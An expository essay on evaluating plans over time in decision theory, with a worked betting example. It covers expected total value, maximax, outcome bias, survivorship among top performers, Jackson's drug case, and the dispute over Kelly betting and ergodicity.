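# Evaluating plans over time: total value, lucky histories and dynamic consistency

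## What are plans, prospects and histories?

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, should choose given its beliefs and values. In its simplest form, it deals with a single choice. Many practical problems involve a series of choices. An investor, a chess player or a doctor managing a chronic illness acts, sees some of the results, and acts again. Sequential decision theory deals with such problems. Computer scientists also study them in planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards).

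Anyone who evaluates action over time must choose whether to compare complete courses of events, by how good each would be if it came about, or plans, by how good each is to adopt when chance will decide part of what follows. The answers can differ greatly. The best course of events within an agent's reach is often one in which a string of improbable gambles succeeds, and an agent that tries to copy it will usually lose.

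### Decision trees

A single decision fits into a table, with a row for each available act and a column for each way the world might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that theorists draw a series of decisions as a tree instead. The tree starts from a root and branches at two kinds of point. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) follows the convention that a square marks a choice point, where the agent picks the branch, and a circle marks a chance event, where the branch depends on something the agent does not control.

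A history is one path through the tree from the root to the end. It specifies every choice the agent made and every chance outcome. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) write a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on.

A plan is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation the agent may reach. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) uses "strategy" and "plan" interchangeably for a sequence of conditional decisions. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, describes a driver who does not know whether a certain road is under construction. The driver plans a route for each case and chooses between them on the day, so this single plan can lead to two different journeys.

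Since chance has a say, adopting a plan does not pick out a history. It produces a prospect, which is a probability distribution over histories. Bowling and colleagues obtain the probability of each history by multiplying along the path:

P(history) = e(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

Here e gives the environment's probability for each observation and π gives the plan's probability for each action, both given everything that came before. If the plan never randomises, π is 1 for the action the plan prescribes and 0 for any other. The probability of a history that the plan allows is then the product of the environment's probabilities along it.

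### Total value and expected total value

The commonest way to put a number on a history is to value each stage and add up. A chess player may care mostly about winning but also enjoy a novel position at move 23 or a surprised opponent at move 38. On the additive approach, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes in his post *Aggregating utility across time*, the total value of the game is the sum of the values realised at all its stages. The expected total value of a plan is then the average of total value over the plan's histories, weighted by their probabilities:

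expected total value = Σ P(history) × total value(history)

Pollock derives the same two-layered structure for plans with contingencies. A plan's expected value is a weighted average of the values of its scenarios, and a scenario's value is the sum of what each action contributes, given the actions before it.

Schwarz rejects the substantive assumption that the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its stages. On this assumption, a barely tolerable life is better than a short and happy one if it is long enough. The ranking also depends, oddly, on where the zero is set. Eleven stages worth 1 each beat one stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life totals −11 and the short one 8. Averaging over stages avoids this but has other problems. For instance, adding one miserable stage to a happy life can be better than adding three moderately good ones, because it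 lowers the average less. Schwarz would have the agent value the whole sequence directly, without assuming that its value is made up of the values of its stages.

Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always define the value of a stage as the change in the value of the whole history when that stage is added. This reconciles the two views trivially, since the stage values then add up correctly by construction, but each may depend on the entire past. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that preferences can be represented by simply adding stage values that depend only on the latest step if, and only if, the preferences meet an additivity axiom as well as the standard axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues prove a similar theorem, which Abel and Ho (2026) restate informally in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. The extra axiom in that theorem also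 allows for discounting. Without discounting, it requires that if an agent faces two histories, each with probability one half, and one extra step can be put in front of either, the agent is indifferent to which history gets it.

Partial plans are also hard to rank by expected value, because adding an unrelated errand can always reverse the order. Pollock imagines an office robot that must take a copy of a document to one of two offices. Going to the first has the higher expected value because the trip requires fewer resources. But going to the second and then recharging the battery may beat it, and going to the first and then recharging beats that. Only a plan that covers everything the agent will ever do avoids this problem, and no real agent can construct one. Even an agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to provide for 2³⁰⁰ situations, about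 10⁹⁰, which exceeds the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe by twelve orders of magnitude. Pollock concludes that real agents should improve one master plan piece by piece instead of looking for an optimum, though he allows that optimal plans make sense where the horizon is short and the actions are few. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, keeps expected value but cuts the decision tree short and attaches to each cut end a subjective estimate of the value of what lies beyond.

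### One unit and three rounds

The following example is small enough for that. An agent starts with 1 unit of wealth and plays three rounds. In each round it has three options:

- keep its wealth;
- stake all of it on a favourable bet, which doubles the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it;
- stake all of it on a long shot, which turns the stake into five times as much with probability 10% and otherwise loses it.

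A long shot is a gamble with a small probability of a large gain. This one is a bad bet on average, but it would be a good one if the prize were more than ten times the stake.

The value of each stage is the change in wealth over the round. If wealth after the three rounds is w₁, w₂ and w₃, total value is (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − w₁) + (w₃ − w₂), which simplifies to w₃ − 1. Ranking histories by total value is therefore the same as ranking them by final wealth. Schwarz's worry about the zero point does not matter here, because every history has three stages, so moving the zero shifts all totals equally.

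An agent that has lost everything has nothing left to stake, so we treat a history as ending when the agent goes broke. The tree then contains 53 histories, 27 in which the agent still has wealth at the end and 26 in which it goes broke. Each option has at most one outcome after which the agent can still play, so a plan that doesn't randomise is a list of three options, one for each round, which the agent follows unless it goes broke. There are 27 such plans.

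On average, keeping multiplies wealth by 1, the favourable bet by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the long shot by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The rounds are independent, so expected final wealth is the product of the factors for the three rounds. Plans that repeat one option throughout give the following results.

| Option in all three rounds | Prospect (final wealth) | Expected final wealth | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|
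| Keep | 1 for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Favourable bet | 8 with probability 21.6%, otherwise 0 | 1.2³ = 1.728 | 0.728 |
| Long shot | 125 with probability 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | −0.875 |

Every mixed plan has an expected final wealth between those in the last two rows. For example, keeping once, betting once and trying one long shot gives 1 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. So three favourable bets have the highest expected final wealth of all 27 plans, and three long shots have the lowest. But the best of the 53 histories, which ends with 125 units, can only come from three long shots.

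### How probabilities change along the way

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B. Decision trees use such probabilities throughout. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) defines the probabilities at a chance event, in the ordinary probabilistic case, as conditional on the whole path that leads to it, including the agent's own earlier choices. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, an agent that has just learned B should set its new probability for A to its old probability of A given B.

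An agent intends to make three favourable bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. At the outset, the probability that it wins all three is 21.6%. This rises to 36% after one win and 60% after two, and falls to zero after any loss. The probability changes because each result rules out some histories, while the odds of the next bet stay the same.

A plan's continuation from a given point is the part that remains to be carried out. After a first win the agent holds 2 units, and the continuation "bet twice more" has an expected final wealth of 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. After a first loss, the expected final wealth is 0. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 2.88 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.728, which is the expected final wealth of the whole plan at the start. Later expected values always average to the plan's initial expected value in this way, provided the agent updates by conditionalisation.

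We can also condition on the final outcome. Given that an agent finished with 125 units, the probability that its first long shot won is 100%, although it was 10% when the agent placed the stake. The calculation is correct, but the agent didn't know the outcome when it had to choose.

One can also fill in the chance outcomes and leave the choices open. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013) does this by removing chance events from a decision tree until only trees of pure choices remain. The probability of each tree is the product of the probabilities of the chance outcomes it assumes. In the example, there is a 0.1% probability that the agent is in a world where all three long shots would win. Betting everything on them is best in that world, but the agent cannot tell beforehand that it is there.

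### Judging before and after the outcome

In *Great expectations*, Morton describes a stranger outside a bar offering a gamble on a fair die. The player pays $100, names a number, and receives $1,000 if it comes up. The average payout is about $167, so the gamble is a good deal in terms of expected value, but five players in six will lose their money. The next morning, a loser who is short of cash berates the self of the night before, who replies that one sixth of the possible futures held a large win.

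The two selves disagree partly because they are judging different things. The self of the night before defends a prospect, the only thing available before the die was rolled, while the self of the morning complains about a history. Economists call these standpoints ex ante and ex post. Someone can consistently say that the bet was worth taking and that it turned out badly. Similarly, someone who plays three long shots and collects 125 units has followed the worst of the 27 plans and got the best of the 53 histories. A good result is some evidence about a plan when the odds are unknown, but it adds nothing when they are known, as they are here.

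The standpoints are connected. Hammond writes that what matters for a decision is the current expectation of its value in retrospect. Expected total value fits that description because it weights the value each history would have in retrospect by that history's current probability. The agent can use these retrospective values without knowing which history will come about.

Between "before" and "after" there are also moments when chance has settled some things but not others. An agent with 2 units after one round is in this position. It can evaluate its options from the decision time onward, scoring each continuation by what may still happen given what it now knows.

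### From histories to plans, and from which moment

To evaluate plans over time, we therefore need to know how to turn a ranking of histories into a ranking of plans, and from which moment the agent should score a plan.

A ranking of histories is not enough to determine a ranking of plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two even gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, 5 can be replaced with 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3. The same happens in the three-round example if the history that ends with 125 units is valued at 2,000 instead. It was already the best history, so the ranking of histories stays the same, but three long shots now have an expected value of 0.001 × 2,000 = 2,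 which exceeds the 1.728 of three favourable bets. The agent needs to know how much better one history is than another, and needs a rule for combining those amounts with probabilities. Taking the expected value is one such rule. Another rule, maximax, ranks plans by the best history each could produce and ignores probability.

An evaluation also depends on when it is made and how long a period it covers. Morton describes a woman who faces twenty choices in quick succession, each between $9,000 for certain and an even chance of $20,000 or nothing. Extra money above $10,000 matters less and less to her, so $10,000 has utility 1 but $20,000 only 1.6. If she considers each choice separately, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 against 0.9 for the sure sum, so she refuses all twenty gambles and leaves with $180,000. If she decides on the series as a whole, she can gamble every time, which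 yields $200,000 on average and a chance of nearly 60% of ending with at least that much. Morton thinks she is clearly better off deciding on the whole series. She does gain money on average that way, but whether she gains utility depends on how sharply her valuation flattens between about $100,000 and $300,000, which the example leaves largely unspecified.

An agent can survey a whole series in advance, but as *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* notes, at any choice point it can enforce only the first decision of a plan, and the rest is up to its future selves. In the three-round example, the agent ranks 27 plans at the outset. If it then wins the first bet, it has 2 units and may rank the nine available continuations afresh. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) defines dynamic consistency as the requirement that the plan that was optimal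 in advance remain optimal at any later time.

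## Why does the best history contain long shots that paid off?

We can find the best expected final wealth in the three-round example by working backwards from the end of the decision tree. At a choice point we use the value of the best branch, because the agent decides which one to take. At a chance event we average the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities, because the agent doesn't control which one follows. Suppose the agent holds w units before the last round. Keeping them is worth w, the favourable bet 1.2w and the long shot 0.5w, so the agent should take the favourable bet, and its position is worth 1.2w. Repeating this calculation for the two earlier rounds gives the 1.728 already found for three favourable bets.

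Maximax differs only in taking the best branch at a chance event instead of the average. Before the last round, keeping is still worth w, but the favourable bet now counts as 2w and the long shot as 5w. The position is therefore worth 5w, and the two earlier rounds raise this to 25w and then 125w. Because maximax treats chance events like choice points, its answer would be correct if the agent could decide whether each long shot wins. Some planning programs make this substitution deliberately to simplify a problem. The calculation does not use the long shot's 10% chance of winning, so the result would be the same if that chance were one in a million.

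Long shots do well under this rule because the best history takes the biggest prize on offer in every round, and longer odds allow bigger prizes. If a gamble either pays a prize or loses the whole stake, its average return is the chance of winning times the prize. A gamble that wins with probability p and multiplies the stake by m on average must therefore multiply it by m/p when it wins. This is 1.2/0.6 = 2 for the favourable bet and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the long shot. The long shot is much worse on average but has the bigger prize because it wins so rarely. A gamble doesn't have to be improbable to appear in the best history, but anyone who offers very large prizes can usually afford to do so only at long odds.

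If we rank the 27 plans by their best histories, the plan of making three favourable bets comes 17th. Each of the sixteen plans above it includes at least one long shot and has an expected final wealth below 1, so an agent that followed it would end up poorer, on average, than if it had kept its unit throughout.

### What foreknowledge would add

An agent that knew in advance how every gamble would turn out would do much better than 1.728 on average, though nowhere near 125. There are six gambles in the example, two in each round, and so 64 ways in which they could turn out together. Call each of these a world. For a plan π and a world s, let V(π, s) be the final wealth that the plan produces in that world, and let E be the average over worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Then

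max over π and s of V(π, s) ≥ E[max over π of V(π, s)] ≥ max over π of E[V(π, s)]

The left side shows the best possible history. The middle shows the average result of an agent with foreknowledge, which picks the best plan for each world separately. The right side shows the expected value of the best plan for an agent without foreknowledge.

In any world, the agent with foreknowledge can't finish with more than the best possible history contains, so its average across worlds can't exceed that amount either. This proves the first inequality. The second compares the agent with the plan that has the highest expected value. The agent could follow this plan in every world, and departs from it only where another plan does better, so it does at least as well in each world and therefore on average. The argument applies to any finite decision tree, provided that the agent's choices don't affect how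 the gambles would turn out.

In each round of the example, the long shot would win with probability 10%. The long shot would lose and the favourable bet would win with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and both would lose with probability 36%. The agent with foreknowledge takes the long shot in the first case, takes the favourable bet in the second and keeps its wealth in the third. On average this multiplies its wealth by 0.1 × 5 + 0.54 × 2 + 0.36 × 1 = 1.94 per round, or 1.94³ = 7.30 over three rounds. The three figures are then 125, 7.30 and 1.728, and the corresponding total values are one unit lower.

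The gap between 1.728 and 7.30 comes from knowing the outcomes in advance, and decision analysts call it the expected value of perfect information. The rest of the gap, from 7.30 to 125, is entirely luck. Even an agent that foresaw every outcome would finish with 125 units only once in a thousand runs. In nearly 5% of runs, it would foresee that all six gambles lose and keep its unit.

No plan available to the ordinary agent achieves 7.30 on average. Before the first round, the agent has the same information in all 64 worlds, so it can't choose differently in different worlds. It could copy the frequencies by choosing at random, taking the long shot 10% of the time, betting 54% of the time and keeping 36% of the time. But this would multiply its wealth on average by only 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 1.2 + 0.36 × 1 = 1.058 per round, or 1.18 over three rounds, which is worse than betting every time.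 The agent with foreknowledge does well because it takes each gamble only when that gamble will win.

The figure of 7.30 also depends on how the two gambles in a round are related. The calculation treats them as independent. If the long shot could win only when the favourable bet would have won too, the figure would be 6.86, and if the two could never win together, it would be 8. The expected values of the 27 plans are the same in all three cases, because the agent can take only one gamble per round.

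### Judging decisions by their results

Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that decision makers can't use the outcome of a decision to improve that decision unless they are clairvoyant. They ran five experiments to test whether people still judge decisions by their outcomes when they know everything the decision maker knew.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, success raised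 the rating by 0.70 on average. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably reduced the effect.

In the medical cases, subjects might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so the third experiment used monetary gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices from −30 to 30. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, his choice still scored higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). In effect, the subjects marked him down for not choosing as someone who knew the outcome would have.

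The fifth experiment set outcomes against good reasoning. Each of 111 students read about another student who drew two cards, winning $20 for each red one. One draw came from an ordinary deck and the other from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. If the student starts with the mystery deck, a red card suggests that this deck is rich in red cards, which is a reason to stay with it, while a black card is a reason to switch. The student always switched, and so decided better after losing than after winning. Even so, when both draws won, 13 of 29 readers became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

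Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge knows less than the decision maker did. If all we know is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody decided badly. Baron and Hershey think people learn this generally useful rule and then apply it where it doesn't belong. They concede that some subjects may not have believed the assurance that the decision maker had no further information. But seven of the eight people they asked after the first experiment said outcomes should not count, and these seven still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment in a preregistered study with 692 online participants and found the effect again.

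### Why the top performer may have followed a bad plan

Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* quotes an example from *Fooled by Randomness*, a book by the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb. A tycoon offers $10 million to anyone who will play Russian roulette once, with one bullet in six chambers. Five of the six equally probable histories end in wealth and one in death. Observers see only the history that happens, and the winner's family and neighbours may take him as a role model.

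A single win here has a probability of five in six, but a long run of wins is a long shot. Someone who plays once a year from the age of 25 has a probability of (5/6)²⁵, or about 1%, of living to 50. If 5,000 people tried this, about 50 would survive, all of them extremely rich.

Taleb concludes that $10 million from Russian roulette doesn't have the same value as $10 million from dentistry, although he grants that both buy the same goods. We can keep his point without valuing the winner's fortune any less. The two histories may be equally good for the person who lives through them, but the roulette player's plan also had a one-in-six chance of killing him.

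Competition among many agents strengthens this effect. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different means and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. A firm with poor average prospects therefore has a reason to take excessive risks if only first place counts.

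The same thing happens in the three-round example. Suppose ten agents make three favourable bets and ten others try three long shots. There is only a 1% chance that any of the second group reaches 125 units, so if anyone comes out ahead, it will almost certainly be a bettor with 8. With a thousand agents in each group, the chance that the richest agent is a long-shot player rises to 63%, so anyone who copies the richest agent will probably be copying the worst plan. On average, the thousand long-shot players turn 1,000 units into 125, while the thousand bettors turn 1,000 into 1,728.

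Risk-taking is only one way this can happen. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, obtain a similar result from success that breeds further success. As Liu and Tsay explain, performance in this model depends on merit and on how strongly early results reinforce later ones. Merit varies less among agents than reinforcement does. The very top agents therefore tend to be those whose early luck was strongly reinforced, and those just below them have the highest expected merit.

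Liu and Tsay illustrate the pattern with 8,297 musical acts that appeared in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. These figures fit the model but don't isolate its mechanism, since a hit may change what an act records next and how its label promotes it.

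Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that repeated selection can have a similar effect even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. The average skill of the survivors may first rise and then fall. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme success may be a poor forecaster. In the three-round example, an agent that always expects long shots to win will be the only one to predict the fortune of 125 units, but it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

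Long shots can be good choices. Interfluidity's *Rational regret* describes a choice between a career worth $1 million over a lifetime and a risky one that yields $100 million with probability 10% and $200,000 otherwise. The risky career has an expected value of $10.18 million, about 98% of it from the lucky tenth. If everyone chooses it, 90% will end up worse off than they would have been in the safe career, even if none of them reasoned badly.

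Even a moderately risk-averse person can have good reason to refuse the risky career, although the blog post claims that only a very risk-averse person would. Someone for whom each doubling of lifetime income adds the same utility, which is a common and fairly moderate assumption, would rank the risky career equal to a certain $372,000 and should take the safe one. Whether a long shot is worth taking depends on its odds and on how much the agent values the prize, and we can't learn either from whether it won or lost.

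### Jackson's drug case

The same question arises in ethics. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, but they disagree about whether actual or expected consequences matter. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes objectivism, the view that the right act is the one whose actual results would be best, from prospectivism, the view that it is the one it would be rational to choose given the limits of what the agent can know. Prospectivists usually take this to be the act with the highest expected utility, though Mason allows exceptions, such as when a risk falls mainly on one person.

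Much of the debate is about an example that Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* traces to Donald Regan in 1980 and Frank Jackson in 1991. In Jackson's version, a physician called Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't find out which.

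If B is the cure, objectivism implies that prescribing B is right and prescribing A is wrong. Jackson thinks it is obvious that Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that A is not the objectively right choice, since one of the other two drugs is certainly better.

A rough calculation supports him. If a complete cure has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, B and C each have an expected value of 0.5, while A is worth nearly 1 because the complaint is minor. Maximax ranks B and C above A because either might cure John. In this case, someone who knew the outcomes in advance could cure him every time, because one of the drugs is a cure in each of the two possible worlds.

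Objectivism and maximax are still different views. In the three-round example, an agent following maximax takes the long shot whether or not it would win. Under objectivism, taking the long shot is right only if it would win, and keeping the unit is right if every gamble would lose. An agent that always did the objectively right thing would average 7.30 units, but nobody has the foreknowledge this requires, so an agent can meet objectivism's standard only by luck.

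It also relies on facts about acts that nobody performs. Hájek remarks in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the agent performs only one act, which trivially has both the best and the worst actual consequences. He therefore suggests that a right act is one that would have the best consequences if it were performed. This makes good sense for drugs, because B would have cured John if Jill had prescribed it. It is less clear that there is a fact about where an unspun roulette wheel would have stopped if someone had spun it, and the figure of 7.30 relies on facts of this kind too.

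The objectivist philosopher Fred Feldman accepts the verdict that Jackson finds absurd, and Mason agrees that the example alone is no argument against someone who does. Objectivists can also reply that we use "right" in more than one sense. If Jill later discovers that John's blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that B would have been the right thing to prescribe, because she is trying to learn something for next time. John can say just as naturally that she was right to prescribe A, since he is assessing how she treated him.

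### A ranking of outcomes is not a rule for choosing

Jackson himself argues that the fact that an act would have the best results is "not in itself a guide to action". A guide has to draw on something present to the agent's mind, and Jill doesn't know which drug would have the best results. She therefore can't use the rule "prescribe the drug that cures" to choose among the three drugs.

A standard objection is that expected utility is often no more help. Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical gain nothing by moving to expected utility. Mason defends prospectivism but agrees that ordinary agents often can't work out what it requires of them, and she doesn't base her defense on its usefulness as a guide.

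Mason also discusses a case of Holly Smith's that turns Jackson's example against prospectivism. A doctor, Harry, can choose among three treatments, any of which might cure his patient. He doesn't know the odds, but he knows that at worst the patient would lose the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third, each worse than the last. A colleague tells him that the first treatment is not prospectively best. If Harry should still play safe and choose it, he should knowingly reject the prospectively best act, just as Jill knowingly rejected the objectively best one. Mason answers that this depends on whose beliefs determine which act is prospectively best. If Harry's do, his colleague has told him only what is best given the colleague's better information.

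These objections show that a rule that uses probabilities can be hard to apply, not that an agent can do without a rule. In the three-round example, maximax selects three long shots, and expected value selects three favourable bets. Maximin, which ranks plans by their worst histories, selects keeping the unit throughout. Under all three rules, 125 units is the best result.

An objectivist can accept this too. Mason notes that Feldman later added an account of subjective rightness to his objectivism. Actual results still determine objective rightness, while subjective rightness is a separate standard for agents who don't know what those results will be.

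Someone could still adopt maximax as the missing rule, but they would need to defend it as a way of dealing with chance. Suppose Jill learns that drug B kills 99 patients in 100 and cures the other one, while drug A relieves the complaint every time. Under maximax she should prescribe B, because its best outcome is a cure and A's is only relief.

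## Why can expected total value rest on a few lucky histories?

If Jill averages over the possible outcomes instead, she prescribes drug A, because a 1% chance of a cure can't make up for a 99% chance of death. An agent that averages also refuses the long shot in the three-round example, but it stakes everything on the favourable bet in every round and ends with nothing in 78.4% of cases. All of its expected final wealth of 1.728 comes from the one history in which it wins all three bets.

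### Twenty rounds of favourable bets

The effect grows with the number of rounds. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the agent stakes everything on the favourable bet each time. Its expected final wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3 units. But it has anything left only if it wins all 20 bets, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004 (one in 27,000). It then holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 units. Every other history ends with 0, so this one contributes all of the 38.3.

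The agent has only a 36% chance of winning both of the first two rounds and otherwise has nothing, so its median wealth is already 0 after two rounds. Each further round multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2 and its chance of having any wealth by 0.6.

Working backwards doesn't change the agent's choice. If it holds 524,288 units before the last round, another all-in bet is worth about 629,000 on average, so it bets again. Unlike an agent following maximax, it would stop if the chance of winning fell below 50%. It would also accept a long shot if the payout were high enough. A long shot that paid 15 times the stake instead of five would multiply wealth by 1.5 on average, and 20 of them would have an expected value of about 3,300 units, all from one history with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

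### The Kelly stake

So far the agent has staked all of its wealth or none. Suppose it can stake a fraction f on the favourable bet. A win then multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so an agent that starts with 1 unit and wins k of n rounds ends with

W = (1 + f)ᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The order of wins and losses doesn't matter. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the average growth rate per round:

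(1/n) ln W = (k/n) ln(1 + f) + (1 − k/n) ln(1 − f)

By the law of large numbers, the share of wins k/n approaches 0.6 as the number of rounds grows. The growth rate therefore approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth in one round. It is highest where its derivative is zero, so 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The agent should stake one fifth of its current wealth each round for the fastest long-run growth. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. For any favourable double-or-nothing bet, the Kelly stake equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The Kelly stake is zero for the original long shot, which loses money on average.

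The following table compares four stakes after 20 rounds.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending above 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| One fifth (Kelly) | 2.19 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Half | 6.73 | 0.51 | 42% |
| All | 38.3 | 0 | 0.004% |

As the stake increases, mean wealth keeps rising, but median wealth rises and then falls. An agent that stakes half its wealth on each of 20 favourable bets will typically lose about half its money. Once the stake exceeds about 39% of wealth, g(f) is negative, so wealth almost certainly shrinks in the long run even though its mean keeps growing.

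The Kelly bettor's best history also consists of 20 wins, but it ends with only 38.3 units and contributes less than a thousandth of the mean. Luck still matters, since the luckiest quarter of results, those with 14 or more wins, account for 58% of the mean. The bettor also has a 40% chance of ending with less than the initial unit, although with 11 wins the loss is under 1%.

### The dispute about growth

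Kelly thought his rule made it unnecessary to ask how much an agent values money. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he considered utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was working on.

The physicist Ole Peters has turned this into a general criticism of decision theory. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a player who starts with $1 and tosses a fair coin, gaining 50 cents on heads and losing 40 cents on tails. If these amounts stay fixed, gains and losses add up, and over many rounds the player earns close to the expected 5 cents per round. If the player instead gains 50% or loses 40% of current wealth, the changes multiply. Mean wealth then grows by 5% per round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a few lucky histories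 raise the mean to about 130 times the starting wealth, while the median falls to about half a percent of it.

Peters and Gell-Mann describe this using ergodicity. A quantity is ergodic in their sense if its expected value is constant and its average over time, for a single agent, converges to that value. The change in wealth per round is ergodic when gains add, and the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic when they multiply. They propose that a rational agent maximises the growth of its wealth over time, which it can do by maximising the expected value of whichever of these changes is ergodic in its situation. For the favourable bet, this gives the Kelly stake. In their view, no utility function is needed, and an average over parallel histories is relevant only to those who can share resources across a large group. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) uses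 the same coin to argue that expected utility can have no connection to what an individual experiences over time.

The coin is a bad bet only because the player has to put all of their wealth into it. If they put in a quarter, a win and a loss together multiply their total wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows.

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1979) grants that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up ahead of him if they play for long enough, but he still prefers to act on his own tastes for risk.

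An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth does best, by that measure, to stake 38% each time in the 20-round game. A Kelly bettor facing the same coin tosses will be ahead of it with probability 58% after 20 rounds and 99.9% after 1,000. But the square-root agent is far ahead in the remaining cases, and the size of its lead matters to it. It values its own 20-round plan as much as a guaranteed 2.19 units and the Kelly plan as much as a guaranteed 1.82, and the gap widens as the game gets longer. A more cautious agent, with utility −1/wealth, would stake only 10%. An agent that values every unit equally would stake everything, and the Kelly bettor's median of 1.5 would give it no reason to switch, because its own mean is 38.

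Expected utility theory can also yield the Kelly stake without appealing to the long run. If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, its expected utility from one bet is g(f), so it stakes one fifth even if it will never bet again. *The Backward Art of Investing Money* therefore recommends maximising long-run growth only to people with this utility function. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets Peters's programme as a recommendation to maximise growth, and quotes his statement that its "modest contribution" is to frame known results as a question of ergodicity.

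Peters's side rejects this interpretation. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) treats the logarithm as a consequence of gains multiplying, with no psychological meaning. On this view, other utility functions, including the square root, give advice that conflicts with growth over time, and the paper warns that people can choose a utility function to excuse reckless behaviour.

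The two sides agree about what will happen to each bettor but disagree about whether that settles what a bettor should want. The argument from growth shows that "it pays in the long run" is a bad defence of going all in, because the all-in bettor is broke in the long run. But the argument can't show that an agent should care only about almost certainly being ahead, regardless of how far ahead. Peters and Gell-Mann also say that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, where a utility function still gives an answer.

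The logarithm is plausible for personal spending, since a second million usually matters less than the first. It is much less plausible for lives saved, because going from 1,000 to 2,000 would be no better than going from one to two.

### When the average is a good guide

The blog post *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* describes two gamblers, Alice and Bob, who each have $100 to spend on lottery tickets. Each ticket has a 60% chance of paying double its price and otherwise pays nothing. Alice can buy 100 $1 tickets, each with its own draw, while Bob can buy only one ticket, at any price. If they spend everything, each can expect to end up with $120 on average. Alice will probably end up within about $10 of that and has less than a 2% chance of losing money, whereas Bob will end up with either $200 or nothing.

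Alice can rely on the average because her results are independent, they add up, and none of them is large compared with the total. The tosses in the 20-round game are also independent, but the all-in bettor's results multiply, so one loss wipes out all earlier wins. The 20 bets therefore amount to a single bet with a 0.00004 chance of success. A group of agents could pool their winnings from separate games, but it would need about 82,000 members for a 95% chance that at least one of them had anything left.

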